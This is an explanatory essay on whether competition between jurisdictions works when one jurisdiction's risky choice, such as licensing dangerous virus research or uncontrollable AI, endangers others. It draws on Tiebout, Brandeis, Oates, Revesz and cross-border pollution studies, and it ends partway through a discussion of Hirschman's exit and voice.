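# Does competition between jurisdictions work when one jurisdiction's experiment endangers all the others?

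## What is the case for letting jurisdictions compete?

A jurisdiction is any territory with its own power to make rules, such as a town, a state within a federation, or a country. Jurisdictional competition occurs when governments offer different rules and services and gain or lose people, firms and imitators as a result. For most of a century, economists and lawyers have argued that many governments, each free to choose differently, serve people better than one government with one set of rules.

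In 1925, for example, Oklahoma's legislature declared that making and selling ice was a public business, like supplying water or gas, and barred anyone from entering it without a licence. A state commission could refuse the licence if the town already had enough ice. Oklahoma was apparently the first state to try this. If the law was a mistake, Oklahomans would pay too much for ice, some of them might leave or vote for a different legislature, and the other 47 states would learn from the mistake without being harmed by it. Now suppose a government licenses a laboratory to make a virus more contagious, or a company to build an AI system that it may be unable to control. If that licence is a mistake, the people it harms may live anywhere, and moving to another state will not protect them. The case for competition was developed for things like ice, police patrols and beaches. Does it still hold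 for viruses and AI systems?

### Moving as a substitute for a market

The economic argument started as an answer to a puzzle about public goods. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson defined these as goods that people enjoy in common, so that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. National defence and clean air are examples. To supply the right amount, a government has to know what the good is worth to each person, and it cannot find out by asking. People who expect to pay according to their answers will understate what they want, hoping to enjoy the good while their neighbours pay for it. People who expect to pay nothing extra have reason to exaggerate. A baker does not have this problem, because customers have to pay for the bread they want. Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, concluded that no market could settle how much to spend on public goods.

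Charles Tiebout, a student in Musgrave's seminar at the University of Michigan in the early 1950s, proposed getting round the problem by letting people shop for a town. Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, reports that Musgrave remembered him making the suggestion jokingly, but Tiebout later published it as a serious argument. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, accepted that Samuelson and Musgrave were right about national spending, where a government takes its population as given and tries to adjust its budget to what those people want. He argued that towns have more or less set budgets, and people move to the town whose budget suits them. A family with children might look for a suburb that spends heavily on schools, while someone else might want a municipal golf course. Anyone who moves to such a place and pays its taxes shows what the services are worth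 to them. Tiebout compared the move to a "shopping trip" and thought that, in a world of separate places, nobody could avoid revealing their preferences this way.

People move to the jurisdiction whose taxes, services and rules suit them best, which economists call sorting. Sorting depends on exit, which means leaving a jurisdiction to escape its rules or their consequences.

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Two towns, Eastham and Westham, have room for 100 households each. Half of the 200 households hate smoke, and a tannery in their town would be as bad for each of them as losing $2,500 a year. The other half hardly mind smoke, and for each of them a tannery would be as bad as losing $400 a year. A tannery would open in either town or in both, and would pay enough local tax to cut each household's tax bill there by $1,000. At first, both towns have a mix of the two kinds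 of household.

If one rule has to cover both towns, a ban is better. Admitting tanneries everywhere would leave each smoke-hater $1,500 worse off and each tolerant household $600 better off, a net loss of $90,000 a year. But if each town can choose its own rule and people can move, households sort themselves, and no official has to find out who minds smoke. The tolerant households gather in Eastham, which admits a tannery, and each gains $600. The smoke-haters gather in Westham, where they forgo a $1,000 tax cut to keep their air clean, which they value more. Compared with the general ban, the two towns together are $60,000 a year better off and no household is worse off, ignoring moving costs.

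Tiebout listed seven assumptions that make the argument work:

1. People are fully mobile, and they move to whichever community best satisfies their preferences, which are fixed.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and spending, and they react to the differences.
3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody down. Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
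5. The services of one community neither benefit nor harm another.
6. Each community has a best size, at which it supplies its services at the lowest average cost per resident.
7. Communities below their best size try to attract residents, communities above it try to lose them, and the rest try to stay as they are.

Tiebout's sixth assumption is that something in each town is in fixed supply, such as a beach. If a town of 13,000 people needs 500 yards of beach and has 600, it cannot double its population without overcrowding the beach. Without some such limit, the theory would not determine the number of towns, and every person might end up forming a municipality of one.

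He did not believe the assumptions were literally true. People know less and move less easily than the model requires, and he held that the more it costs to move, the worse the match between what people want and what they get. If lifeguards won higher wages, taxes would rise in beach towns, and a resident who never swam would have to decide whether the tax saving was worth the trouble of moving inland. He also noted that the argument applied "with less force" to state governments than to towns. He did not discuss countries, where the second and third assumptions are weaker still and border controls limit the first.

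The evidence that people vote with their feet is mixed. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) review the main tests in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*. Banzhaf and Walsh found that people moved into areas where toxic industrial pollution had fallen, much as the smoke-haters do in the example. Eberts and Gronberg found that incomes within a school district vary less in metropolitan areas with more districts, which is what sorting should produce. But Rhode and Strumpf, who expected sorting to make communities more different over the long run, found that they had grown more alike. One possible reason is that employers need many kinds of workers nearby, which keeps towns mixed.

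Sorting can also go wrong even when no town's problems spill over into the others. *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2011) models a metropolitan area with realistic incomes and housing markets. In the model, ideal sorting with a flat tax per head in each town raised welfare by 2.67 per cent of average household income compared with a single metropolitan government. Under property taxes, which American towns mostly rely on, the gain disappeared and the average household was slightly worse off than under the single government. This happened because poorer households bought small houses in rich suburbs, where they paid little tax and used the good schools. Assigning households to the right towns while keeping the property tax restored 80 per cent of the gain. Competition between towns therefore needs a proper price of entry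 as well as freedom of movement, and Tiebout's assumptions do not guarantee one.

### Trying a policy in one place first

In Tiebout's model, towns already know how to run their services, and the only unknown is who wants them. Another argument for competition starts from the premise that governments don't know which policies work. Its best-known statement comes from the Oklahoma ice case.

The New State Ice Company held a licence for Oklahoma City and had put $500,000 into the business. A man named Liebmann bought land there and began building an ice plant without applying for a licence, so the company sued to stop him. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Liebmann by six votes to two. Justice George Sutherland wrote for the majority that ice was an ordinary private trade, like baking or shoemaking, and that the law protected existing firms from competitors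 against the public's interest. He added that Oklahoma could not justify the law as an experiment, because states may not experiment with certain essentials of liberty.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented because he thought the legislature had reasons a court should respect. Oklahoma had regulated the trade for seventeen years before passing the law, and at most 235,000 of its two million people then lived in places with even "a semblance of competition" between ice makers. His larger argument was that nobody knew how to end the Depression, and he doubted that anyone could work out the answer without trial and error. A federation had the advantage that one state could "serve as a laboratory" and test a new social or economic policy on itself. The idea of a policy laboratory, a jurisdiction that tries a new policy from which others can learn, comes from this dissent.

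The experiment Brandeis defended was, ironically, a law to keep competitors out of the ice business. But competition between firms is separate from competition between states. If a state suppresses competition between ice makers, competition with other states will show in time whether that was wise.

States have copied one another in this way. *Strength in Diversity?* (Garcia-Milà, McGuire and Oates, 2017) gives several examples. Five states set up "rainy-day funds" in the 1970s, with explicit rules for saving in good years and spending in bad ones. Many others followed in the 1980s, and at the paper's last count only five states lacked one. California's limits on vehicle emissions came before the national ones, and the Massachusetts health reform came before the federal Affordable Care Act. These successes were chosen with hindsight, so they cannot show how often states experiment well or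 how often others learn the right lesson. They do show that the mechanism exists and that it doesn't require anyone to move to another state, since legislatures can copy laws directly.

Friedrich Hayek offered a more general theory of why trial and error should need rivals. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) argued that competition is worth having only where people do not know the answer beforehand, just as it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone knew who would win. He argued that competition in markets brings out facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, partly by disappointing people who had expected something else. Vanberg and Kerber (1994), in *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*, extended this idea to governments and treated competition between them as a process that creates knowledge. Hayek himself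 had come close to this idea in *The Constitution of Liberty*, when he wrote about state monopolies in pensions and medical care. He granted that a single organisation designed by the best experts might be the most efficient one available when it opened, but he doubted that it would stay so. He warned that turning today's best knowledge into a compulsory standard may be the surest way to stop new knowledge from appearing.

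Hayek admitted that his argument is hard to test. If we don't know what there is to discover, we can't measure how much of it competition has found. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he thought history clearly showed that the competitive ones did better. But that evidence comes from economies in which one firm could go bankrupt while the rest carried on.

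### When local choice beats a single rule

Wallace Oates, whose empirical work of 1969 rescued Tiebout's article from thirteen years of near neglect, put the case for decentralisation in its most exact form. His decentralisation theorem of 1972 concerns a public good that people consume within geographical parts of the total population. It also supposes that any given level of the good, in any jurisdiction, costs the same whether the central or the local government provides it. Under these conditions, the theorem holds that it is always at least as efficient for each local government to supply the Pareto-efficient level for its own area as for the centre to supply any one uniform level everywhere. (A level is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one resident better off without making another worse off.)

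The proof is that each locality could choose the same level the centre would have set for everyone, so local choice cannot do worse, and it will usually do better where tastes differ. Tiebout's argument relies on people moving, but Oates's also holds if they stay where they are and elect a government that gives them what they want.

Oates's decentralization theorem compares local governments with a central government that sets the same policy everywhere. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2007) identifies this uniformity as an implicit assumption. Oates defended it by arguing that local governments know local tastes and costs in a way that a central agency, which would need that knowledge to tailor its policies to each town, is unlikely to. The theorem therefore depends partly on this information gap, and it weakens as central governments become better informed.

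Koethenbuerger also offers a simple model of what happens when the benefits of a service cross the border. There are two regions. Region *i* spends *gᵢ* on a public good, and its residents enjoy

*Gᵢ = gᵢ + αgⱼ*,

where *gⱼ* is the other region's spending and *α* is the share of its benefit that crosses over, from zero to just under one. Residents value the good at *θᵢv(Gᵢ)*, where *θᵢ* measures how much they care about it and each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. A region that decides for itself spends until *θᵢv′(Gᵢ)* = 1, that is, until the last dollar brings a dollar's worth of benefit to its own residents. It ignores what the neighbours receive. A central government counts the benefit on both sides of the border, but has to set one level for both regions and so aims at the average taste. Each system makes one mistake, and *α* decides which mistake is worse.

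Suppose *v* is the logarithm and one region values the good twice as much as the other, with *θ* at 6 and 3. Local choice then produces more total welfare until *α* reaches about 0.43. If the regions are more alike, with *θ* at 5 and 4, central choice produces more once *α* passes about 0.12. When people want similar things, they gain little from choosing separately, so even a modest spillover can make central choice better. This matters for dangers like a pandemic because people in different countries presumably differ less over whether they want to survive one than over how their schools should be run, although they may differ a good deal over how much risk to accept for a cure.

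Easier movement does not always strengthen the case for local choice either. In *Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility*, Bloch and Zenginobuz (2015) found that greater mobility favoured centralisation in their model, partly because jurisdictions that compete harder for residents provide less of the public good.

### The limits the authors set

A spillover, which economists also call an externality, is a benefit or harm that one jurisdiction's choice causes in another. In *An Economic Theory of Fiscal Decentralization*, Tiebout (1961) gave the example of a community that sprays for mosquitoes, which also reduces bites in a neighbouring community that doesn't spray. He also observed that public goods differ in how far they reach. An air-raid siren in Los Angeles protects people a block away better than people forty blocks away, and does nothing for people in Maine.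 A soldier defending California, however, defends Maine equally.

The fifth assumption in Tiebout's 1956 article, the founding text of jurisdictional competition, rules out spillovers. When he dropped it later in the article, his first example was Dutch elm disease, since a town is better off if the next town sprays its trees. Where such effects are large enough, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated", and he pointed to the state police and the FBI as bodies that exist because local police forces cannot handle everything. He added that the problem is smaller in practice where like-minded suburbs lie side by side. That is some reassurance when harm travels a few miles, but not when it can travel round the world, because nobody can arrange for every jurisdiction to be like-minded.

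Oates excluded spillovers too. His theorem covers goods that people consume within their own area, and Garcia-Milà and colleagues list the absence of important spillovers as a condition for its validity, alongside the absence of large savings from central provision. They mention smoke from power plants, which the federal environmental agency regulates because the wind carries it into other states. Oates did not think every spillover called for central control. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he proposed that the central government pay part of the cost of local services that benefit outsiders, with a larger share where the outside benefit is larger.

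In the famous sentence of his dissent, Brandeis wrote that a state may try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". People who quote him tend to overlook this limit, and he offered no argument for it. He hardly needed one, because the market for ice was local. As he observed elsewhere in the opinion, ice from a distant plant cannot compete with ice made on the spot. The damage from a bad licensing law would therefore be local too. Sutherland's objection concerned Liebmann's liberty within Oklahoma, and nobody in the case had any reason to ask how the law might affect other states.

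A few pages before he warned against compulsory standards, even Hayek accepted that governments may require motorists to carry insurance for the injuries they cause, because the rule protects other people and leaves drivers to look after their own interests.

The outcome for the two towns changes if the wind spreads the smoke from Eastham's tannery over both at full strength. Eastham's residents still gain $600 each and still want the tannery, but every household in Westham now loses $2,500 and gets none of the tax. Together the towns are $190,000 a year worse off than under a general ban. People who hate the smoke can't escape it by moving. A Westham household that swaps places with one in Eastham will breathe the same smoke but save $1,000 in tax. Smoke-haters therefore have a reason to move towards the tannery, and anyone who inferred their tastes from their moves would wrongly conclude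 that they liked it.

The case for competition therefore requires that the harm from a jurisdiction's choice stay inside that jurisdiction, and that people who dislike the choice can escape its consequences by moving. Either condition can fail on its own. A factory that poisons a river harms people in other jurisdictions downstream, but they may still be able to move to another valley. If a town poisons only its own wells, the harm stays local, but residents are trapped if they cannot sell their houses. A pandemic virus that escapes from a laboratory breaks both conditions, because it spreads across borders and people cannot escape it by moving.

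## What do jurisdictions do when others bear the harm?

A government deciding whether to license a risky project can weigh its own residents' gains and losses and ignore everyone else's. Suppose the project brings its host a benefit *b* and causes a total expected harm *H*, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the harm falls evenly on *n* jurisdictions, the host suffers only *H/n*. A host that ignores harm to others will therefore permit the project whenever *b* > *H/n*, although the world gains only when *b* > *H*. With *b* = 10, *H* = 100 and *n* = 20, the host gains 10 and suffers harm of 5, so it ends up 5 better off. The other nineteen jurisdictions lose 95 between them, so the world loses 90.

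The home share is the fraction of a project's expected harm that falls inside the jurisdiction that permits it. Here it is 5 per cent, and at these figures any government with a home share below 10 per cent will agree to the project. If the harm per person is the same everywhere, the home share equals the host's share of the population. A country with a sixth of the people at risk would reject the project. A country with a hundredth of them would accept it even if the benefit were only 2, so a company looking for a host has reason to approach small countries first.

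Now suppose each of the twenty jurisdictions has such a project. If all go ahead, each jurisdiction gains 10 from its own project and suffers 5 from each of the twenty, or 100 in total. All would be better off if none went ahead, but a government that refuses on its own gives up 10 and spares its residents only 5.

This assumes that the host gives no weight to harm to outsiders, and even a small weight would change the result. If the government counted each dollar of harm abroad as six cents of harm at home, it would put the cost of the project at 10.7 and refuse. Governments may well give outsiders that much weight, whether from sympathy, fear of reprisals or treaty obligations. Tiebout's fifth assumption rules out spillovers, so the evidence has to come from places where one government's pollution reaches another government's residents.

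### Dirtier water near the border

Rivers are convenient for studying this question because water flows one way. Sewage released just above a border harms hardly anyone in the country that released it. If it is released further upstream, it passes many more of that country's people before crossing the border, so the country bears more of the harm. Most of the studies measure biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen used up over five days as the organic matter in a litre of river water breaks down. Sewage raises this measure, and the effect fades as the water flows downstream.

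*International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), by the economist Hilary Sigman, used records from a United Nations monitoring network to compare international rivers with domestic ones. Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, report her result as 40 per cent more pollution where streams leave a country. Sigman's estimates changed when she allowed for fixed differences between countries, so part of the gap may exist because some countries are more polluted overall, not because their rivers cross a border.

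The data are limited and may be biased. *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (Sigman 2002) used the same network and counted 291 stations that reported this kind of pollution, but only 96 were on shared rivers, most of them in Europe. Upstream countries also have a reason to report their cleaner readings, and downstream countries their dirtier ones. The paper also examined whether countries that trade heavily with each other treat shared rivers better, since trade gives them discreet ways to reward or punish a neighbour. It found a slight improvement, mainly outside the European Union. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman 2015) found a similar pattern for dams, with more of them some distance upstream of foreign countries, and some evidence that water treaties and multinational finance reduce the tendency.

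A better test follows the same stretch of river while the government in charge changes. Under the American Clean Water Act, the federal environmental agency can let a state take over issuing and enforcing pollution permits, and it has done so for all but three states. In 2005 Sigman compared readings at the same stations under federal and state control. *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (Lipscomb and Mobarak, 2017) reports that she found water quality about 4 per cent worse downstream of states that had taken over, at a cost of $17 million a year, a modest sum for a country of that size. Because state borders don't move, her design could not show how pollution changes with distance from them.

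County borders in Brazil moved because counties often split, and the number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. A monitoring station that had been far from the edge of its county could end up just upstream of a new border, while still beside the same river and town.

Lipscomb and Mobarak began with a model of what a selfish county would do. A river runs through the county and leaves it at point *B*. At each point *x* the county decides how much polluting activity *q* to allow. The activity is worth *u(q)* to the people there and costs them *c* per unit, and each unit puts one unit of pollution in the water, which decays at rate *α* as it flows. If people live evenly along the river, the county allows activity up to the point where

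*u′(q) − c = (1 − e^(−α(B − x)))/α*.

The left side is what one more unit of pollution is worth to the people at *x*. The right side is the harm that unit does to county residents between *x* and the border, *B*. This harm is largest far upstream and falls to zero at *B*, where the county lets people pollute as if nobody lived below them. When a county splits in two, *B* moves closer for everyone in the upper half, and the new upper county allows more pollution along its whole stretch.

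The model predicts that pollution rises at an increasing rate as a river approaches the exit border, that the slope changes abruptly at the border, and that rivers crossing more borders are dirtier. Lipscomb and Mobarak tested these predictions with 5,989 quarterly observations from 372 pairs of stations between 1990 and 2007. Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent for every kilometre nearer the exit border, at an increasing rate, and each extra border crossing added 3 per cent. The slope also changed at the border, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Satellite images of night-time lights suggested that pollution followed this pattern because counties let more settlements grow near the river in their downstream parts. Sewage from places without proper drains is the main source of water pollution in densely populated areas of Brazil.

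The main worry about the study is that counties do not split at random. A district might break away because it is growing fast, and a fast-growing district would pollute its river whoever governed it. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore compared counties that had all split but whose new borders fell at different distances from the stations. They allowed each stretch of river its own trend over time and checked that the pattern was absent in the years before a split. Growth alone could explain one or two of the four results, but it is unlikely to explain all of them.

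They also used data on river-basin committees and mayors' political parties, and found smaller border effects where neighbouring counties could negotiate more easily. In their simulations, when a county gave people downstream half the weight of its own residents, the acceleration and the break in the pollution curve were hard to see. Brazilian counties thus seem to give people downstream much less weight than that, even though the counties in the study shared a state government.

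American states behave in a similar way. Grant and Langpap used a national survey of randomly chosen river sites, because officials usually put monitoring stations where they expect trouble, or avoid putting them there. They compared sites within 50 miles of the point where a stream leaves its state with sites further inside. Water quality, measured by dissolved oxygen, was 3.5 per cent worse near the exit. Oversight of polluting firms was 38 per cent worse and the delivery of conservation programmes 9 per cent worse, so officials' effort fell much more than water quality did. One weakness is that state borders don't move, so Grant and Langpap had to compare different places rather than the same place before and after a border change. Another is that they filled in the years between surveys with readings that weren't randomly sampled.

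In research they cite from China, pollution at provincial borders fell when the authorities held upstream officials more accountable. This is evidence that officials' incentives contributed to the pollution, not just some peculiarity of land near borders.

### Smokestacks and the wind

With air pollution, a government or a firm can reduce the share of the harm that falls at home by choosing where to build. Konisky and Woods, in *How states make their own air pollution somebody else's problem*, trace complaints about pollution from other states back at least to 1907, when Georgia persuaded the U.S. Supreme Court that fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee threatened its forests, orchards and people.

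To find out whether such cases are typical, Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017), in *Gone with the Wind*, used factories and other sites that generate large amounts of hazardous waste to estimate where air polluters would have located if the wind didn't matter. These sites have similar needs, such as roads, workers and land, but the wind does not carry their waste away. The sample included 16,211 air polluters and 20,536 waste-generating sites, according to the Indiana University release *Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017).

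The three researchers report in their summary for the American Journal of Political Science that the odds of finding an air polluter rather than a waste site were 22.4 per cent lower at the point farthest upwind in a state than on its downwind border. The effect was stronger for plants with highly toxic emissions and in states that spent heavily on attracting industry, and weaker in states with strong environmental programmes. The differences between states suggest that public policy played a part. But the locations alone don't show whether officials encouraged firms to build there. A firm might prefer the downwind edge because fewer voters there will complain to the state capital. Earlier research had found little sign that states enforced their air-pollution laws less strictly near downwind borders.

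In *Downwind and Out*, Morehouse and Rubin (2026) checked the historical locations of American coal and gas power plants against county and state borders and the prevailing wind. Coal plants tended to be where less of their own county or state lay downwind. Plants burning natural gas, which is much cleaner, showed no such pattern. If awkward borders or the need for open land explained where coal plants were built, gas plants should have shown some of the same tendency. The comparison is imperfect because coal arrives by rail or barge and gas by pipeline, and the two kinds of plant were mostly built in different decades.

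Morehouse and Rubin also calculated that within six hours, half of coal plants' emissions had left the state and 99 per cent had left the county. A county that approves a coal plant gets the jobs and tax revenue, while almost all the pollution goes elsewhere. Emissions are not the same as harm, because the air is dirtiest close to the chimney, but the county's share of the harm must often be very small.

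Taller chimneys can also carry pollution beyond a state's borders, and national law made this problem worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set standards for the air inside each state but did not directly limit how much pollution a state could send out. States could therefore meet the standards by letting plants build taller chimneys. In 1970 the United States had two smokestacks taller than 500 feet. By 1985 it had more than 180, including 23 over 1,000 feet. Rules on stack height that followed amendments to the act in 1977 have since reduced the problem.

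### Would states lower their standards anyway?

The chimney figures come from *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997). Richard Revesz is a law professor best known for defending competition between states. In 1992 he had argued against the idea of a race to the bottom, in which states keep loosening their environmental rules to attract firms until every state has dirtier air than its residents want. The idea was then widely accepted among American legal academics and was a standard argument for federal minimum rules. Revesz admitted that he had taught it himself for a few years.

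In a race to the bottom, states supposedly undercut one another's environmental rules to attract jobs, even if all the pollution stays within their own borders. Revesz asked why they should. A state with environmental rules is in effect selling firms the right to locate there, and people usually think competition between sellers is good.

He relied on a model that Wallace Oates, who formulated the decentralisation theorem, published with Robert Schwab in 1988. Each jurisdiction chooses a tax on capital and an environmental standard. More capital raises wages, but residents have to give up tax revenue or clean air to attract it. Under competition, the tax just covers the services firms use, such as police and fire protection. The standard settles where a little more clean air would cost residents as much in wages as it is worth to them. No jurisdiction has a reason to loosen its standard further,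 because its residents would lose clean air they value more than the extra wages, and the outcome is the best available for everyone.

Revesz accepted that the model's conditions often fail. A very large firm can extract rules that are too lax, but a state that firms badly want to be in can hold out for rules that are too strict. The model predicts lax standards where states tax capital by more than the cost of the public services it uses, and strict standards where they subsidise it. States might therefore race, but nobody could say in advance in which direction, and a federal minimum would help only if standards were too lax. He added that even if states did race downwards, fixing environmental rules nationally would push them to compete over something else, such as workplace rules or taxes.

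His critics included Kirsten Engel, who surveyed state officials and found that nearly a third of environmental regulators said their state had changed a standard because another state's was less strict. A substantial minority of states had relaxed rules to attract industry. Yet most studies at the time found that such rules had little influence on where firms went, so Engel argued that states were giving up clean air for almost no gain. Daniel Esty argued that states act strategically, unlike the small sellers in a textbook market, and that environmental harm can be irreversible. Peter Swire argued that industry has a political advantage because it is better organised than the people who breathe the air.

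Revesz answered that sellers in ordinary markets also adjust to one another's prices. He added that relaxing a rule does damage only if the rule was not already too strict, which Engel's survey could not show. In response to Swire, he pointed out that industry lobbies in Washington too, and Swire conceded that he had not compared the two levels of government. These are fair replies. Revesz had shown that a downward race doesn't follow from the theory, but he had no more evidence than his critics on whether actual standards started out too strict or too lax.

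Later evidence doesn't fully support either side. In *Environmental Federalism*, a 2014 survey of the empirical work, Daniel Millimet concluded that stricter rules do drive away the most polluting industries. For most other industries, environmental costs are too small a part of total costs to matter much. States therefore have reason to compete over rules for the dirtiest plants but little reason to do so for the rest. Millimet also found no evidence for the usual claim that local governments are better than central ones at giving people the environmental policies they want. However, Sigman (2007), in *Decentralization and Environmental Quality*, found that river pollution varies more from place to place in federal countries, as one would expect if local governments were adapting policy to local conditions.

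Revesz treated pollution that crosses state borders as a separate problem and supported federal control of it. In the chapter *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, he called the argument for it "analytically unimpeachable" where states cannot bargain with one another. His defence of competition depends on residents weighing all the harm a factory does against the wages it brings. If they suffer only a twentieth of the harm, they will accept a factory that does up to twenty times as much damage as it is worth to them, and competition for factories will not correct the mistake. Hall (2008), in *Political Externalities, Federalism, and a Proposal for an Interstate Environmental Impact Assessment*, observes that even the strongest advocates of state control concede this point.

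Downwind states could in principle pay an upwind state to clean up, but Revesz, in *The Control of Interstate Environmental Externalities in a Federal System*, gives three reasons why they rarely do. The law does not make clear whether the upwind state has a right to pollute or its neighbours a right to clean air, so the states can't agree on who should pay. The group of affected states changes from one source of pollution to the next, which makes it hard to form habits of cooperation. And showing whose pollution is causing the damage takes expensive scientific work. Even so, Revesz does not think spillovers justify national rules for everything. Drinking water, for example, is almost entirely a local matter. For air pollution, he suggests limiting how much may cross a state line and letting each state decide how clean to keep its own air.

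A uniform national policy may do nearly as well as an ideal one. Banzhaf and Chupp (2010), in *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, estimated that the United States would lose about 31.5 per cent of the benefits of an ideal air pollution policy if each state acted in its own interest, but only 0.2 per cent if one uniform policy covered every state. Koethenbuerger's two-region model involves the same trade-off between ignoring harm to neighbours and ignoring local differences. In this case, ignoring harm to neighbours was far worse.

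Part of the reason is that the first reductions in pollution are cheap and later ones get steeply more expensive. States that ignore their neighbours always set the price of pollution too low, in the range where a slightly higher price could have produced large, cheap reductions. A uniform national price is too high in some places and too low in others, but it is roughly right on average. It also falls in the range where further reductions are costly, so firms' emissions don't change much when the price is somewhat wrong. Banzhaf and Chupp explain in *Which level of government should regulate air pollution* that setting the price too high therefore tends to cause less distortion than setting it too low.

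### From steady pollution to rare disasters

Nobody can repeat the Brazilian study for pandemics. But the home-share calculation doesn't depend on how often the harm occurs, because *H* can be a small daily loss or an enormous loss with a tiny probability, so the motive should be the same. Countries are also unlikely to be more considerate of each other than Brazilian counties or American states, which share a national government, national courts and, mostly, a language with their neighbors.

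The sizes of these effects, 3 per cent from Brazil and 22.4 per cent from the American factories, can't be used to estimate how many dangerous experiments governments will permit. A few per cent more sewage does roughly a few per cent more damage, but the decision to allow a dangerous experiment is closer to a yes or a no, and one mistaken approval could cause nearly all the harm that ever occurs.

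Much of the evidence also concerns pollution that governments and firms could direct elsewhere, by putting chimneys near a border or building them higher. A host government can't direct a pandemic away from its own people, because a virus that escapes from a laboratory infects the staff and their neighbours first, wherever the laboratory stands. This should make governments more careful with such dangers than they are with smoke, though a small country may still bear only 1 or 2 per cent of the total harm.

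Pollution also continues long enough for people to object. Georgia could sue while the smelters were still running, and Chinese officials could clean up a river after their superiors began paying attention to it. In his dispute with Esty, Revesz said that irreversible harm is a reason for caution at whatever level of government decides, not a reason to prefer one level over another. That is a good answer when the harm is local, because the people who would suffer it can vote for caution. If 95% of the harm would fall abroad, most of the people with a reason to want caution can't vote in the jurisdiction that decides.

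The largest difference is in what anyone can measure. Suppose an accident would do the world 1,000,000 worth of harm and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. The expected harm is 100 a year, as in the example at the start. If a government permits the work for fifty years, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that no accident will happen. In that case, the government will have gained 10 a year, and monitoring stations downstream will have recorded no harm.

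A government that believes the chance is one in 200,000 will put the expected harm at 5 a year and conclude that the whole world gains from the work. More concern for foreigners would not change its mind, because it already counts them in full and its error is in the estimated chance. Such disagreements are less likely to last over river pollution, because both sides can test the water. A central authority would also face this problem. Banzhaf and Chupp's uniform policy did so well because its price was about right on average, but for an accident that has never happened, a national or world regulator might set the price wrong by a factor of ten.

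## What is the right to leave worth when the danger is everywhere?

People who think their government has misjudged a danger can stay and argue, or they can leave. Defenders of jurisdictional competition put great weight on leaving, for three reasons. It protects the people who go, as when a family moves away from a chemical plant and stops breathing its fumes. It disciplines governments, because a town that loses taxpayers has reason to change. And it makes staying a kind of consent, since people who could have left but didn't have presumably accepted the terms.

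Exit can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A couple who move out of a polluted town protect themselves, but their departure alone won't pressure anyone to clean it up. If enough others follow and the town cleans up, residents who couldn't afford to move will benefit too.

The American law professor Ilya Somin calls leaving "foot voting" and thinks it works better than the ballot box. Somin (2018), in *Foot Voting, Decentralization, and Development*, points out that one ballot may have only a one in a million, or one in a hundred million, chance of changing the outcome. Voters therefore have little reason to inform themselves. Before the 2014 congressional elections, only 38 per cent of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives. People choosing where to live will get what they choose, so they have good reason to find out about it. In *Foot Voting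 and the Future of Liberty*, Somin adds that foot voting is a better form of consent than the ballot.

These advantages depend on whether moving changes what happens to the person who moves. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic can't escape it by moving from Belgium to Chile. They also have no reason to learn how carefully each country supervises its laboratories, because knowing wouldn't affect where they should live. On this question, foot voters are as powerless as ballot-box voters and have as little reason to be well informed.

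### Why a common risk drops out of the choice

Suppose the welfare of person *i* in jurisdiction *j* is

*Wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − lᵢⱼ − mᵢR*.

Here *s* is what the local services are worth to that person after tax, and *l* is the cost of local risks such as crime or flooding. *R* is the size of a common risk, and *m* measures how much the person minds it. Anyone choosing between jurisdictions *j* and *k* compares

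*Wᵢⱼ − Wᵢₖ = (sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ) − (lᵢⱼ − lᵢₖ)*.

The term *mᵢR* is the same in both places, so it cancels.

Suppose services are worth 50 in one country and 60 in another, which can afford better schools because it taxes a dangerous laboratory. Local risk reduces that value by 10 in the first country and by 12 in the second, where people living near the laboratory face occasional chemical leaks. The laboratory also exposes both countries to the same risk of a pandemic. One person would pay 1 a year to remove that danger and another would pay 40, but each gains 8 by moving to the country with the laboratory. An official who counted the new arrivals would conclude that both people approved of the laboratory.

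The same was true of the tannery whose smoke covered two towns. Here, even if moving were free and instant, it would reveal nothing about *R*. This problem is different from the usual criticism of Tiebout, which is that people cannot move as freely as he assumed.

Real dangers are rarely so evenly spread. New Zealand had very few Covid deaths in 2020, and anyone who had moved there beforehand was safer for it. If *R* is a little smaller in one place, people can take the difference into account when they choose where to live, and migration will show how much they value it. Migration still won't show how much they mind the part of *R* that is the same everywhere. New Zealand stayed safe by closing its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents, so most foreigners who decided to leave home once the pandemic had begun couldn't move there.

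Somin accepts some restrictions of this kind, such as temporary quarantines to limit the spread of disease, in *Designing Institutions that Promote Foot Voting and Minimize Potential Downsides*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post on the last chapters of *Free to Move* (2020). Other governments thus have a good reason to keep out people who have reason to flee a contagious danger.

### Leaving, complaining and consenting

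In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how firms, organisations and states recover from decline. Dissatisfied members can leave, or they can complain, vote and organise, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps people from leaving before they have tried to improve things. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing customers did them little harm, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained most.

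Exit could do similar damage where a government permits something dangerous to the whole world. If the residents who object most strongly move away, the politicians who approved the project face fewer opponents at the next election. The people who left are no safer, as they would have been if the danger were local.

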